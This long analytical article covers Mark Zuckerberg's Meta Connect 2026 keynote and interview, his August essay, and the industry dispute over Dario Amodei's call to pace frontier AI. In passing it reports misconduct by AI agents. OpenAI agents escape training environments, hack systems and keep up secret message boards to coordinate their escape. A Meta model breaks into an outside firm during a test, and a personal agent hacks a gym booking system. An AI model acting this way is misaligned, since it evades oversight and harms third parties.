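# Mark Zuckerberg's pushback against AI doom at Meta Connect 2026

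## Meta, Connect and the September 2026 dispute over slowing AI

Mark Zuckerberg is the founder and chief executive of Meta, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. On September 23, 2026, he opened Connect, Meta's annual conference, with a speech that contrasted the company's optimism about artificial intelligence with predictions that the technology could end in catastrophe. The argument was already two weeks old. A researcher had quit Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, and accused the industry of gambling with people's lives. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had then asked the leading developers to slow down together. Several of his main competitors agreed with him, but Zuckerberg did not.

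### Zuckerberg, Meta and Connect

Zuckerberg started Facebook in 2004 as a student at Harvard, and he still controls the company to a degree that is rare among public companies of its size. Most of his shares carry ten votes each, giving him more than half of all shareholder votes. Because other investors cannot outvote him, his opinion on questions like how fast to build AI largely determines company policy.

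Connect began in 2014 as a conference for Oculus developers. Oculus was a virtual-reality headset maker that Facebook bought that year. At the 2021 conference, Zuckerberg renamed the whole company Meta, after the metaverse, a network of shared virtual worlds where he expected people to work and meet. Meta spent tens of billions of dollars on the idea, but its virtual worlds never drew a mass audience.

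Meta had been doing AI research all along, but it changed course sharply in the summer of 2025. It paid roughly $14 billion for a 49 percent stake in Scale AI, a firm that prepares training data, and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Zuckerberg called the goal "personal superintelligence", a superintelligent assistant that serves one person's goals. By the 2026 conference, the main product on stage was Muse, a consumer AI agent, and the glasses and other wearables were largely ways to use it.

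Meta had also recently faced a different kind of safety dispute. *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the company agreed in August to pay about $18 billion to settle claims by dozens of state attorneys general that it had misled consumers about the harm its platforms could do to children and teenagers.

### The vocabulary of the dispute

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, and frontier labs are the companies that build them. An AI agent answers questions and also carries out tasks for a user, such as booking a trip or buying something. This matters for safety because an agent's mistake can be an action it has already taken, rather than just a bad answer from a chatbot.

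Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what its users or makers intend. It is a problem because developers train a model on examples and rewards rather than writing its behavior line by line, and the model can learn to pursue something slightly different from what they intended. Superintelligence means AI that exceeds human ability across most intellectual work.

Recursive self-improvement is AI improving AI, so that each version speeds up development of the next. Some early figures come from Anthropic, whose main model is Claude. Quartz (2026) reported in June that Claude accounted for more than 80 percent of the contributions to the company's code, and that engineers were merging eight times as much code a day as two years before. In a March survey of 130 Anthropic employees, the median respondent estimated that AI help had roughly quadrupled their own output. These figures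 describe people working much faster with AI, while the worry about recursive self-improvement is what happens as people do less and less of the work.

"AI doom" refers to the view that advanced AI may cause catastrophe, up to human extinction, or to talk of that view. People mostly use the term for others' opinions, often to dismiss them. Even Amodei used a version of it this way in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), which urged readers to avoid "doomerism", meaning both the belief that doom is inevitable and a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risk. Eight months later, he complained that Anthropic is accused of doomerism for supporting regulation.

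### Coxon's resignation

During the summer of 2026, OpenAI models escaped their training environments and carried out two hacks, which raised alarm about the safeguards around AI agents, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). On September 6, *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who believed that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the labs shared safety standards.

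Two days later, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X. He worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, in which it learns from vast amounts of text. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reproduces his posts. Coxon wrote that he had spent three years on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic and that "neither company is acting responsibly." He accused both of racing straight to self-improving superintelligence. He added that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives tone this down to the press.

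The Associated Press, in *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), put the audience at 100 million people within two days, and the view counter on the first post later reached 172 million. Coxon had moved to Anthropic from OpenAI only a few months earlier, drawn by its reputation for safety, as the reporter Amrith Ramkumar explained in a public-television interview carried by TPT. Some headlines implied that he had spent all three years at Anthropic. In Ramkumar's account, Coxon was criticizing the whole industry rather than Anthropic in particular. He had concluded that no private company could develop AI safely while it competed with the others and with China, and he wanted government to step in.

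Coxon put the chance that AI ends humanity at roughly 10 percent. Nobody can measure such a probability, so the number mainly reflects how worried he is. There are better reasons to take him seriously. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that he gave up his equity in Anthropic in order to leave, which makes it hard to read the warning as a sales pitch for powerful AI. He pointed to incentives, telling her, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reported that his former colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

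### Amodei's three steps

Anthropic's chief executive answered on Saturday, September 12, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Amodei (2026) wrote that AI companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on risk has time to keep up. He specified that this does not mean halting training or technical progress, and he expected progress to still seem fast.

His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. His second was the escaped OpenAI agents. They had done little damage, but he argued that a swarm with the same misalignment and greater capabilities could do a great deal. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, or as early as March 2027, such a swarm might take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions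 of dollars in damage.

Amodei also had to explain why he now wanted to slow AI development, an idea he had thought pointless in 2023, when a well-known open letter called for a pause. He argued that models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models are good enough to learn from, and that an extra year or two of research on them, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk.

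The plan begins with what he called embedded evaluators. Each frontier company would give an outside team, such as the evaluation group METR, "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would check that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of finished models and their training processes. Without something like this, no company could verify that a rival was really slowing down. Anthropic committed to this step immediately and unilaterally, and called on governments to require it of the other frontier companies. Parekh (2026) writes in *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'* that the evaluators get desks, badges and company laptops, and may publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic can redact material for security, legal, commercial or confidentiality reasons, but the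 evaluators can say publicly when a redaction mattered.

Amodei compared these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thought the comparison undermined itself, since bank supervisors are there because the government demands it and can impose heavy fines. He also asked who would pay the evaluators. If they earn a fraction of what the engineers beside them earn, they will eventually apply for the engineers' jobs; if they earn the same, the money comes from people invested in Anthropic. Amodei's call for governments to require the arrangement partly answers the objection about government power, but not the one about pay.

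The next proposal is "democratic coordination", in which frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei conceded that some useful forms of this are legally difficult and would need government support. The obstacle is antitrust law, which exists largely to stop competitors from agreeing to limit output. According to Parekh, Amodei raised the possibility of a waiver in a footnote. Amodei preferred a series of capability checkpoints. A model that could break out of common sandboxes, the sealed environments for testing software, would need certified alignment properties before its maker could release it. He thought a cap on computing power would be easier for companies to game.

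The last step is "global coordination", in which the United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible", with proper attention to how anyone would verify them. For China, as Parekh recounts, Amodei sketched four levels of ambition:

- A ban on using AI for biological weapons, which he considered feasible.
- Testing before release through a global standards body, which he thought would be hard to enforce.
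- A speed limit on recursive self-improvement, modeled on the SALT treaties that capped American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, which he placed at the edge of the possible.
- A full pause, which he thought unlikely any time soon.

Amodei proposed negotiating with Beijing while holding it back, and these aims are in tension. He reasoned that democracies can slow down only as far as their lead over authoritarian countries allows, so he asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry criticized the plan.

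Amodei has since detailed the domestic part in a sequel, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed on December 2 in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei listed five elements that American legislation should contain at a minimum: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing itself. He also rejected the idea that companies' legal liability for harm is enough alone to ensure safety.

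### Supporters and opponents

By the evening of September 12, three of Amodei's chief rivals had publicly backed him: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is part of SpaceX, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Their endorsements were general. Reuters reported that they supported Amodei's call for companies to work together to "pace the frontier", and ABC News, in *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026), likewise reported that Altman and Musk supported the proposal. Neither outlet reported that any of the three had promised to let in embedded evaluators, as Anthropic had, or had accepted a particular limit on his own company. Such support commits them to little until somebody writes the rules. Still, it was strange for the heads of competing companies to agree publicly that the competition was moving too fast.

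Karpf was also unimpressed. He believed Amodei was sincere, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, was preparing to sell shares to the public, and would benefit from every part of the plan. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells chips to AI companies, objected to the slowdown itself. He said at a conference on September 15 that a company that finds a product unsafe should pause and fix it, but that otherwise companies should "run as fast as they can".

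President Donald Trump went further than Huang. On Monday, September 14, he posted that AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "is a HOAX" and called efforts to limit the technology part of a "SICK conspiracy" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' claims 'conspiracy' against AI, data centers*, 2026). He also presented himself as a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). Basu (2026) used his phrase *I am the Hoax Buster* as a headline. Trump's position also created a practical problem for Amodei. Anthropic could admit evaluators without anyone's permission, but it needed the federal government's legal help to coordinate with other American companies, and only the government could negotiate a deal with China.

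Zuckerberg made his own position public the next day, with a post on X against a coordinated slowdown.

### Chronology, July to October 2026

- July: Meta ran an advertising campaign about AI.
- August: Zuckerberg published an essay setting out the reasoning behind his optimism.
- September 8: Meta launched Muse. Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on the same day.
- September 12: Amodei published his three-step plan, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis backed it.
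- September 14: Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax.
- September 15: Zuckerberg posted his reply to the calls for a slowdown.
- September 23: Zuckerberg gave the Connect keynote at Meta's headquarters in Menlo Park, California.
- October: Meta released new AI models.

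## What Zuckerberg said at Connect and to NBC News

Zuckerberg restated his position in the Connect keynote on September 23, eight days after his post on X. He told the audience what Meta believes about AI but mostly didn't say why. He gave more of his reasons in a video interview with the technology journalist Joanna Stern, which she recorded the Friday before and published as the keynote ended.

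### The opening of the keynote

Zuckerberg called this a "wild time to be building", Huamani and Ortutay (2026) reported in the first sentence of their Associated Press article, *Meta bets big on wearable AI, new AI agent*. They wrote that he "acknowledged" it, which makes it sound like a concession. But they quoted only those five words, which could just as easily express excitement at a developer conference.

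He began by saying that the AI industry openly holds "a wide range of views" about what is coming. That month, Coxon had quit Anthropic over the danger, while Huang had urged companies to run as fast as they could. At Meta, Zuckerberg said, "we are optimists because we believe in people."

Zuckerberg's faith in people answers only some of those he disagreed with. It is a reason to expect that most users will do good things with powerful AI. But it does little to address Amodei's fear that a swarm of AI agents would do things nobody intended, or the risk of biological weapons, where a handful of malicious users could cause great harm even if everyone else is decent.

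In *The M-pire Strikes Back*, the technology columnist M.G. Siegler (2026) thought Zuckerberg had never looked so comfortable on stage. Siegler heard the opening as partly a dig at "the Doomers", although Zuckerberg named no opponent in the sentences the Associated Press quoted. Siegler also noticed that Zuckerberg used the idea of empowering people to connect the old Facebook with the new Meta. Siegler had heard this many times and found it hollow, but Muse changed his mind somewhat. He could see how an agent would help people, but not how Meta's earlier AI image and video generators would.

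Zuckerberg also called building "an act of love" through which his company expresses its way of understanding the world, according to *Zuckerberg defiende «empoderar a las personas» con la IA* (Pérez, 2026), a report that drew on the Spanish news agency EFE. This does little to answer people who worry about AI risk. Hardly any of them had accused Meta of malice; they complain that well-meaning people are building something they can't yet control.

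Zuckerberg also said that the idea of empowering people had become "surprisingly controversial". That is a bit unfair to the other side. Amodei didn't object to empowering people; he wanted capabilities to improve more slowly and some models to pass alignment checks before release. The two still disagree, because such checks mean that people get some models later or never, and Zuckerberg thinks access to AI is itself what makes people safer and better off.

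### His four claims about AI

Zuckerberg then listed Meta's beliefs, starting with the belief that the best way to a good future for everyone is to "put power in people's hands". Meta plans to do this through Muse, which he called the centerpiece of its vision. According to *Meta Bets Its Future on Muse as Zuckerberg Pitches Personal Superintelligence* (2026), a summary of reporting by the newsletter Platformer, he expects Muse to grow into a personal superintelligence that billions of people use to accomplish their goals. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, told the audience that having an agent had been a sign that someone was "completely AI-pilled", or a convinced enthusiast, and that Muse would bring agents to everyone else.

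"Power" here could mean the ability to get things done, or control over the tool people use to do them. Muse may help its users get much more done, but Meta still decides how it works and what it will refuse to do, and Zuckerberg controls Meta. Billions of people could gain the first kind of power while Meta gained a great deal of the second.

Next he said that empowering people is "the source of prosperity in the world". He could have supported this historical claim with evidence, but Huamani and Ortutay quoted none. A weaker version is easy to believe, since literacy and cheap computers, for example, made people richer by letting them do more for themselves. But books and ordinary computers don't pursue goals of their own, so someone can accept Zuckerberg's view of earlier technologies and still think that highly capable AI agents are different.

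His third claim was that "the highest purpose of superintelligence is creation and invention — not automation". This is a value judgment, and many people who fear for their jobs would probably agree with it. But Wang and other Meta executives showed Muse helping with everyday life, and the tasks that Huamani and Ortutay listed were errands that Muse automates, such as planning travel, booking reservations and ordering groceries. Zuckerberg could reply that people who spend less time on errands have more time to create things. That may be true, but Meta would still be selling automation and hoping that customers use the time they save to invent things.

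Pérez cited this passage as one of at least two important moments when Zuckerberg used the word "superintelligence". President Trump had announced the day before that the United States would replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" in its official documents, and had told the United Nations that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to regulate the technology. Meta had put the word in the name of its AI division a year earlier, so Zuckerberg was not necessarily echoing the president.

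Zuckerberg's last claim was that safety would come from spreading the technology widely and creating "the right checks and balances", rather than leaving it to a few people. Of the four claims, this is the closest to an argument. He sees a danger that whoever controls the most powerful AI could dominate everyone else, and his remedy is to make sure that nobody has it alone. In July he had given a further reason, quoted by Knapp (2026) in *Mark Zuckerberg Is 'Skeptical' of Silicon Valley Approach to AI*, that it is "literally impossible" for a single benevolent superintelligence to be aligned with everyone at once. His 6,500-word August essay makes the full case for sharing superintelligence with as many people and businesses as possible, as CBS News' *5 takeaways from Zuckerberg's essay on his vision for superintelligence* explains.

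Concentration of power is a serious worry, and a slowdown run by a few leading companies could make it worse. But wide distribution does not solve the problem Amodei and Coxon were describing. If a model tends to pursue goals that nobody gave it, giving it to a billion people doesn't remove that tendency and creates many more opportunities for damage. Distribution helps only if the well-behaved agents can contain the others, and Zuckerberg gave no reason to expect that in the passage the Associated Press quoted.

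"Checks and balances" is also vague. The phrase comes from constitutional government, where courts and legislatures can stop a president. Zuckerberg did not say in that passage who would have comparable authority over an AI company. He may have meant that the many users of AI would check one another, or that competing companies would. Neither would necessarily be able to stop Meta from releasing a model.

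Wide distribution would also suit Meta commercially. Heer (2026), in *'Mark'*, quotes a profile of Zuckerberg from the magazine *Colossus*, which puts the potential audience for Meta's AI at 3.6 billion people. According to the profile, Meta's competitors and investors think that if AI models become cheap and interchangeable, the profits will go to companies that already have customers' attention, and Meta has more of it than almost anyone. If models don't, they think Meta needs only to stay within about six months of the best ones. This commercial interest doesn't make Zuckerberg wrong about safety. Karpf made a similar point about Amodei, whose plan would benefit Anthropic, and in both cases the argument has to be judged on its merits.

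Zuckerberg did briefly discuss one risk, privacy. Pérez reported that he barely addressed the strongest criticism of Meta's camera glasses, that they let wearers record people without their knowledge. He mentioned the light that shows when the glasses are recording and Meta's measures against tampering with it.

### The admission about the metaverse

Zuckerberg also conceded to the audience that he had been wrong to expect virtual reality and the metaverse to reach the mass market before AI. He said that AI "will be much bigger and more important", and that when it came first, Meta "shifted our focus to building the best devices for personal superintelligence". According to Siegler, Zuckerberg had said before that Meta may have gotten the order wrong, but had not openly acknowledged the change of focus until now.

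The mistake was expensive. According to the summary of Platformer's reporting, Reality Labs, Meta's division for virtual reality and glasses, has lost more than $85 billion since 2021. Meta plans to spend up to $145 billion on infrastructure and other capital investment in 2026 alone, the summary adds, so the new bet is already larger than the old one. Meta is also continuing with the earlier hardware. It announced a much lighter virtual-reality device at the same event and will build Muse into the operating system.

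At the same conference five years earlier, Zuckerberg had renamed his company after a forecast that turned out to be wrong. He was now making another confident forecast, and the earlier mistake affects how much weight to give his optimism. In his defense, he got the order of two products wrong, noticed, and responded quickly. Plenty of people who predict catastrophe have also been wrong about AI. But Meta's shareholders paid for the metaverse, whereas a mistake about the dangers of superintelligence could harm people who never bought anything from Meta.

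### The interview with Joanna Stern

Stern went to Menlo Park for an early look at the new products and interviewed Zuckerberg on September 18, three days after his post on X and before Trump spoke at the United Nations. Reuters credited the interview to NBC News, and Stern posted the full video on YouTube.

In her newsletter piece *Exclusive Mark Zuckerberg interview*, Stern (2026) joked that the questions about glasses and agents came with a "real tiny one: Will AI kill us?" Reuters reported Zuckerberg as saying that "there's a lot of rhetoric that is filled with doom". He said he was "quite optimistic" and expected "a very positive future for everyone". He thought developers should focus on making AI systems understand what their users want and be discreet with what they learn, rather than on catastrophic scenarios.

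Calling a warning rhetoric doesn't show that it is false. Amodei's warning about a botnet run by misaligned agents was fairly specific and included a date. Zuckerberg could have argued that such agents won't exist by then, or that defenders will be able to stop them. In the remarks that Reuters and Stern published, he instead objected to the gloom and offered his own expectation.

Asked about the proposed slowdown, Zuckerberg told Stern that he did not think AI companies need "some kind of industrywide coordination to not necessarily mess this up". He said each lab should watch for problems, and when it finds one, "you just take the time that you need internally" to proceed safely. Reuters ended the first quotation at "coordination", which makes it sound like he rejected coordination in general. His full sentence claims only that labs can avoid disaster without it. Yildirim (2026) wrote in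 the Gizmodo article *Zuckerberg Is Feeling Himself, Rejects Calls for Cooperation on Safety* that Zuckerberg considers coordination useless, which is stronger than what he said. Stern paraphrased him as saying that every AI company can police itself.

Zuckerberg argued that companies have reason to police themselves even if slowing down could lose them customers. He said there is "plenty of commercial incentive to get this right", because people won't adopt a product they don't trust. In his September 15 post he had pointed to competition and legal liability, according to CNA's *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI labs have enough incentive to build safely* (2026). He also told Stern that alignment is "the most important next capability to get right" if AI is to be useful to many people. On this view, safety research is part of making a good product, and a company that neglects it will lose business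 to competitors that pursue it.

He gave Muse as an example. He said Meta had held it back for a few months and that this "wasn't a sacrifice that we made", because the delay was right for both users and the company. He thought other labs should delay a release when they have doubts about its safety or alignment.

Zuckerberg's argument has some merit. People can give Muse access to their bank accounts and email, and an agent that emptied an account by mistake would be a disaster for Meta as well as for the customer. Siegler wrote that many people distrust Meta, which is a big problem for a product like Muse, and he thinks this is why the company focused so heavily on security from the beginning. If he is right, the incentive Zuckerberg described had already influenced Meta's decisions.

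However, the Muse example is weaker than it looks. Zuckerberg said that Meta delayed the agent "because we wanted it to be a better product for people". Delaying a product to improve it doesn't show that Meta would also delay one that customers already liked because of a danger they couldn't see, especially if a rival was about to release something similar. Coxon thought companies would cut corners in that situation.

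Customers can also punish a company only for harm they know about, and mostly for harm to themselves. Yildirim reported that Meta had recently admitted that one of its models broke into an outside firm's system during a cybersecurity test. The victim was not a customer, and the break-in happened during a test, so no customer's decision about whether to trust a Meta product could have prevented it. Legal liability might help, but the victim could sue only after the harm was done.

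Self-policing also depends on a lab being able to see its own problems, and the dispute is partly about whether it would. Zuckerberg said a lab should slow down "when it sees that there are issues". Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, doubted that any lab's monitoring was good enough for much more scaling at full speed, and Amodei wanted embedded evaluators partly because outsiders cannot easily check a company's assurances.

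Zuckerberg's competitors were building some of the coordination he considered unnecessary. The day after the keynote, Yildirim described a report by The Information that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were setting up a standards body, tentatively named Standards Frontier for AI. It would support outside groups that test models before release, set qualifications for safety auditors, and define how companies report incidents. None of this requires a company to slow down. According to people familiar with the matter, the Trump administration had considered an order to create a similar body, modeled on the private organization that regulates American stockbrokers, but dropped the idea after Zuckerberg and other industry leaders opposed it. His preference for leaving each lab to itself therefore seems to have had some influence in Washington before he explained it to Stern.

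### Whether people can trust Meta

Stern spent much of the interview on trust. Zuckerberg told her he expects that most people will eventually wear smart glasses with a personal agent that sees what they see, hears what they hear and speaks quietly in their ears. She wrote that such an agent, which Meta would provide, would have access to an extraordinary amount of a person's private life.

She asked him whether Meta had made its new glasses without cameras in response to privacy concerns. In Heer's account, Zuckerberg avoided the question by answering whether Meta had developed the glasses in the past two months to deal with recent criticism instead. Nobody can design and manufacture glasses that quickly, but Heer pointed out that people had been raising ethical questions about cameras in ordinary-looking glasses for about three years, which would have given Meta plenty of time to respond.

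Meta's record makes these questions harder to dismiss. Yildirim recalled a 2025 Reuters report that the company had approved rules allowing its AI tools to have "sensual" chats with children. In another case from that summer, a flirtatious Meta chatbot persuaded a retired man to visit it at a New York apartment that did not exist, and he died on the way. More recently, users sued Meta, claiming that its glasses had captured intimate images of them and that these images then went to contractors in Kenya who were helping to train its AI. Meta blamed the contracting firm.

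This record is also evidence about commercial incentive. If people reliably abandoned companies they didn't trust, Meta should have lost many of its users by now. Heer thinks people will keep using its services however many bad stories appear about them. Zuckerberg could argue that an agent is different from a social network, because someone willing to scroll through Instagram may still refuse to give Meta a bank password. Muse was only two weeks old at the time of the keynote, so it was too early to tell whether users would make that distinction.

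## The August essay that sets out his argument

The beliefs Zuckerberg listed at Connect came from *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay he published on Meta's website on August 10, 2026. Heath (2026), in *Zuckerberg on his pro-AI manifesto*, reported that Zuckerberg had spent a month or two writing it. Zuckerberg told Heath that Meta was "very close to having substantially stronger models" and that he wanted people to know his values before those models arrived. He saw the essay partly as a way to recruit staff.

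### The 2025 letter and the July campaign

Zuckerberg had made a much shorter attempt a year earlier in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter dated July 30, 2025, in which he promised to bring personal superintelligence to everyone. He wrote that others in the industry wanted to automate all valuable work and leave humanity living "on a dole of its output". In *Mark Zuckerberg is Out of Ideas*, Karpf (2025) counted 616 words in the letter and thought Zuckerberg had said almost nothing.

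The letter and the essay differ most on safety. In 2025 Zuckerberg expected superintelligence to raise new safety concerns, and he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". For AI companies, open source usually means publishing a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*, took the remark as a sign that Meta might publish less. By August 2026 Zuckerberg was arguing that restricting access was the greater danger, and Meta was about to resume open releases after a pause. He didn't mention his earlier caution.

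The essay's title came from a 45-second advertisement, "The Future Is for Everyone", the center of a campaign Meta launched on July 23, 2026. Communicate Online's *Meta launches new campaign positioning AI as a tool for human connection* described it as the company's clearest brand campaign about AI so far. The narrator complains that "some people" will have you believe AI makes us less connected, then invites viewers to call Meta "whatever the hell you want" because it is betting on people. The Next Web's *Mark Zuckerberg launches an AI-optimism campaign, and a jab at the doomers* took "some people" to mean Anthropic and OpenAI.

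The film contains very little AI. Engadget's *Meta's pro-AI ad campaign is conspicuously light on AI* noted that the film's last 15 seconds show Meta's smart glasses but don't mention AI. Two marketing experts made related complaints in Fortune's *'Call us whatever the hell you want'* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Mara Einstein, a media studies professor at Queens College in New York, said Meta showed people having a great time but ignored their basic question of how AI will affect them on its platforms. Ana Babic Rosario of the University of Denver thought Meta was inviting viewers to judge AI by what Facebook originally stood for instead of by its recent reputation. The previous week, employees had sued Meta, alleging that it used AI in a round of 8,000 layoffs that fell disproportionately on people on medical, parental or family leave.

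The professors were right that having connected people through Facebook is little evidence of whether Meta can control an AI agent, though a 45-second advertisement could not reasonably be expected to answer Amodei. Zuckerberg made an actual argument five days later in a *Wall Street Journal* op-ed, and then at full length in August. The Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026) summarized the op-ed.

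### The case for spreading superintelligence

Zuckerberg names three principles: individual empowerment as the source of prosperity, invention as the main purpose of superintelligence, and balance of power as the foundation of safety. The first two explain why he expects the future to be good.

For the first, Zuckerberg points to inventors who began as outsiders, including two brothers with a bicycle shop and a bookbinder's apprentice who worked out how to generate electricity, evidently the Wright brothers and Michael Faraday. Faraday is an awkward example because he made his great discoveries while employed by the Royal Institution in London. Zuckerberg allows for this, writing only that major advances rarely come from established institutions "alone".

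Zuckerberg argues for invention by saying that a person can ask only so many questions in a day, but a superintelligence could invent useful things for that person without limit.

The third principle carries the argument about safety, which goes roughly like this:

1. People hold different values, and some of their interests conflict.
2. A single superintelligence would have to favor some values over others, so it could not be benevolent to everyone.
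3. Whoever controlled it would have power that nobody could check, and history gives little reason to trust such power. The same goes for an AI that controlled itself.
4. When many people and institutions have power, they compete with and restrain one another.
5. So the safest course is to give superintelligence to as many people and businesses as possible.

The first two steps are convincing. No AI could satisfy everybody about taxes or religion. But alignment researchers mostly worry about something more basic, an AI that pursues goals nobody chose. People who disagree about almost everything else still don't want to die, and a system that reliably respected that preference would be a big achievement even if nobody liked its positions on taxes.

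Zuckerberg's argument depends mostly on the fourth step, which he supports with thought experiments. One person with a superintelligent lawyer would win cases he deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now. Similarly, one person with a superintelligence for cybersecurity could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, they would use it to find and repair the weaknesses first.

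The lawyer example assumes that everyone's lawyer is equally good. But Zuckerberg also says in the essay that Meta will offer a free version, and that customers who want more computing power will bid for it in an auction. A rich litigant could then buy more computing power than a poor one. Brandtzaeg (2026) argued in *No Zuckerberg, The Future is Not Just For Individuals* that auctions in general allocate resources by purchasing power rather than need. The poor litigant might still be better off than today, when he may have no lawyer at all, but that would not make the two sides equal.

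### Misuse

Zuckerberg has some evidence for his argument in cybersecurity. He argues that widely used open-source software has proved more secure because more people can find and fix its flaws. He also says that widely available open models helped Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, with repairs after its recent security incident. One of OpenAI's escaped agents had caused that incident during an internal test, so keeping a model inside a lab doesn't make it harmless either.

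But he doesn't rely on everyone having the same abilities. He writes that defenders "must always have a greater balance of power and resources" than the people they guard against. He expects them to have more computing power and sometimes better models, and he would give the government early access so that it can repair critical systems first. This is sensible, but it means accepting his opponents' point that releasing a model to everybody at once can be dangerous, since defenders need a head start. The remaining disagreement is about how long that head start should be.

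Biology is a harder case for his argument because the sides are not evenly matched, as they are in his examples. Opponents who both have superintelligent lawyers can answer each other. But if everyone has a superintelligent biologist, one person can release a pathogen, and the others have to develop, test and manufacture a treatment while people are already sick.

Zuckerberg recommends humility here. He points out that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely done so on a serious scale, perhaps because there is little money in it. He wants labs to keep reducing the risk in their models, and governments to control dangerous materials and approve treatments faster. He would adjust the strategy if harmful examples started to appear.

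Casey Newton, who disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, objected in Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* that this does nothing about a harm we can't learn from and then fix, such as an engineered pandemic, where the first example might be the catastrophe. Zuckerberg's historical point is also limited, because the past record reflects how hard such weapons were to make and will be a poor guide if AI makes them much easier.

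Open release makes the problem worse, since a company cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. Transformer's *America's sloppiness could boost China's AI race* reported that top closed models refuse more than 90 percent of hazardous biology prompts, whereas Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, refuses 26.9 percent. Another developer could train its open model to refuse more, so this result doesn't mean that every open model must be as permissive. The research group SecureBio estimated that Kimi K3's biology abilities were about eight months behind those of the best closed models, a delay that gives defenders limited time.

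Smaller harms are already appearing. Jason Koebler describes one in 404 Media's *Mark Zuckerberg Posts Deranged 6,500-Word Essay About Giving Everyone AI Superintelligence*. An Australian man asked his agent to sign him up for gym classes, and it hacked the booking system, disadvantaging other customers. The man meant no harm, but his agent pursued his goal and paid too little attention to anyone else. This is a natural way for billions of personal agents to go wrong. The example is stronger than Koebler's complaint that Zuckerberg never considers that some people will use their agents badly, which goes too far because Zuckerberg does discuss misuse.

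### Loss of control

Zuckerberg addresses the fear that AI could escape human control and, at worst, put humanity "in peril". He proposes having many agents, aligned to different people's goals, that check and compete with one another. He adds that having several frontier labs whose models have different values would help. He told Axios (*Zuckerberg*, 2026) that he was "more worried about centralization" than about any of the specific risks others discuss.

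He also redefines alignment. He thinks most labs use it to enforce a central set of values, while he wants agents to share the goals and values of the person they serve, within legal and safety limits. He argues, as he later did to Stern, that people won't adopt what they don't trust. He concludes that if billions of people use and scrutinize personal agents, "we will have solved alignment to individuals' interests", and that this should be enough for a safe future.

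This inference doesn't work, because adoption would show that people trust their agents, and that trust could be mistaken. An agent might book restaurants flawlessly for years, then behave differently once it is more capable or there are signs that nobody is monitoring it. Users see how an agent handles their own errands but very little of what the model does elsewhere, so even billions of users might be unable to notice the difference.

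Agents also might not restrain one another. If billions of people use agents built on a few Muse models, a dangerous tendency in one model would probably show up in all its copies. Zuckerberg's theory relies on agents competing, but in the OpenAI incident they cooperated. Platformer recounted that they created secret message boards to coordinate their escape and recreated them after OpenAI deleted the first ones. Having several labs with different values, as Zuckerberg suggests, would help with this, provided that the labs don't all train their models in similar ways.

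Several critics thought he had underestimated superintelligence itself. *Annotating Mark Zuckerberg's Latest Thought Leadership Essay*, on the blog Pixel Envy, counted 55 uses of the word and no definition. The economist Alex Imas agreed that more intelligence should empower people but, in remarks quoted by Transformer, saw no world in which we control superintelligence. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, cited the recent break-ins by AI models, including one of Meta's. Chan and Ortutay (2026) report in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that Aguirre asked what made Meta think anyone could control something so much more capable.

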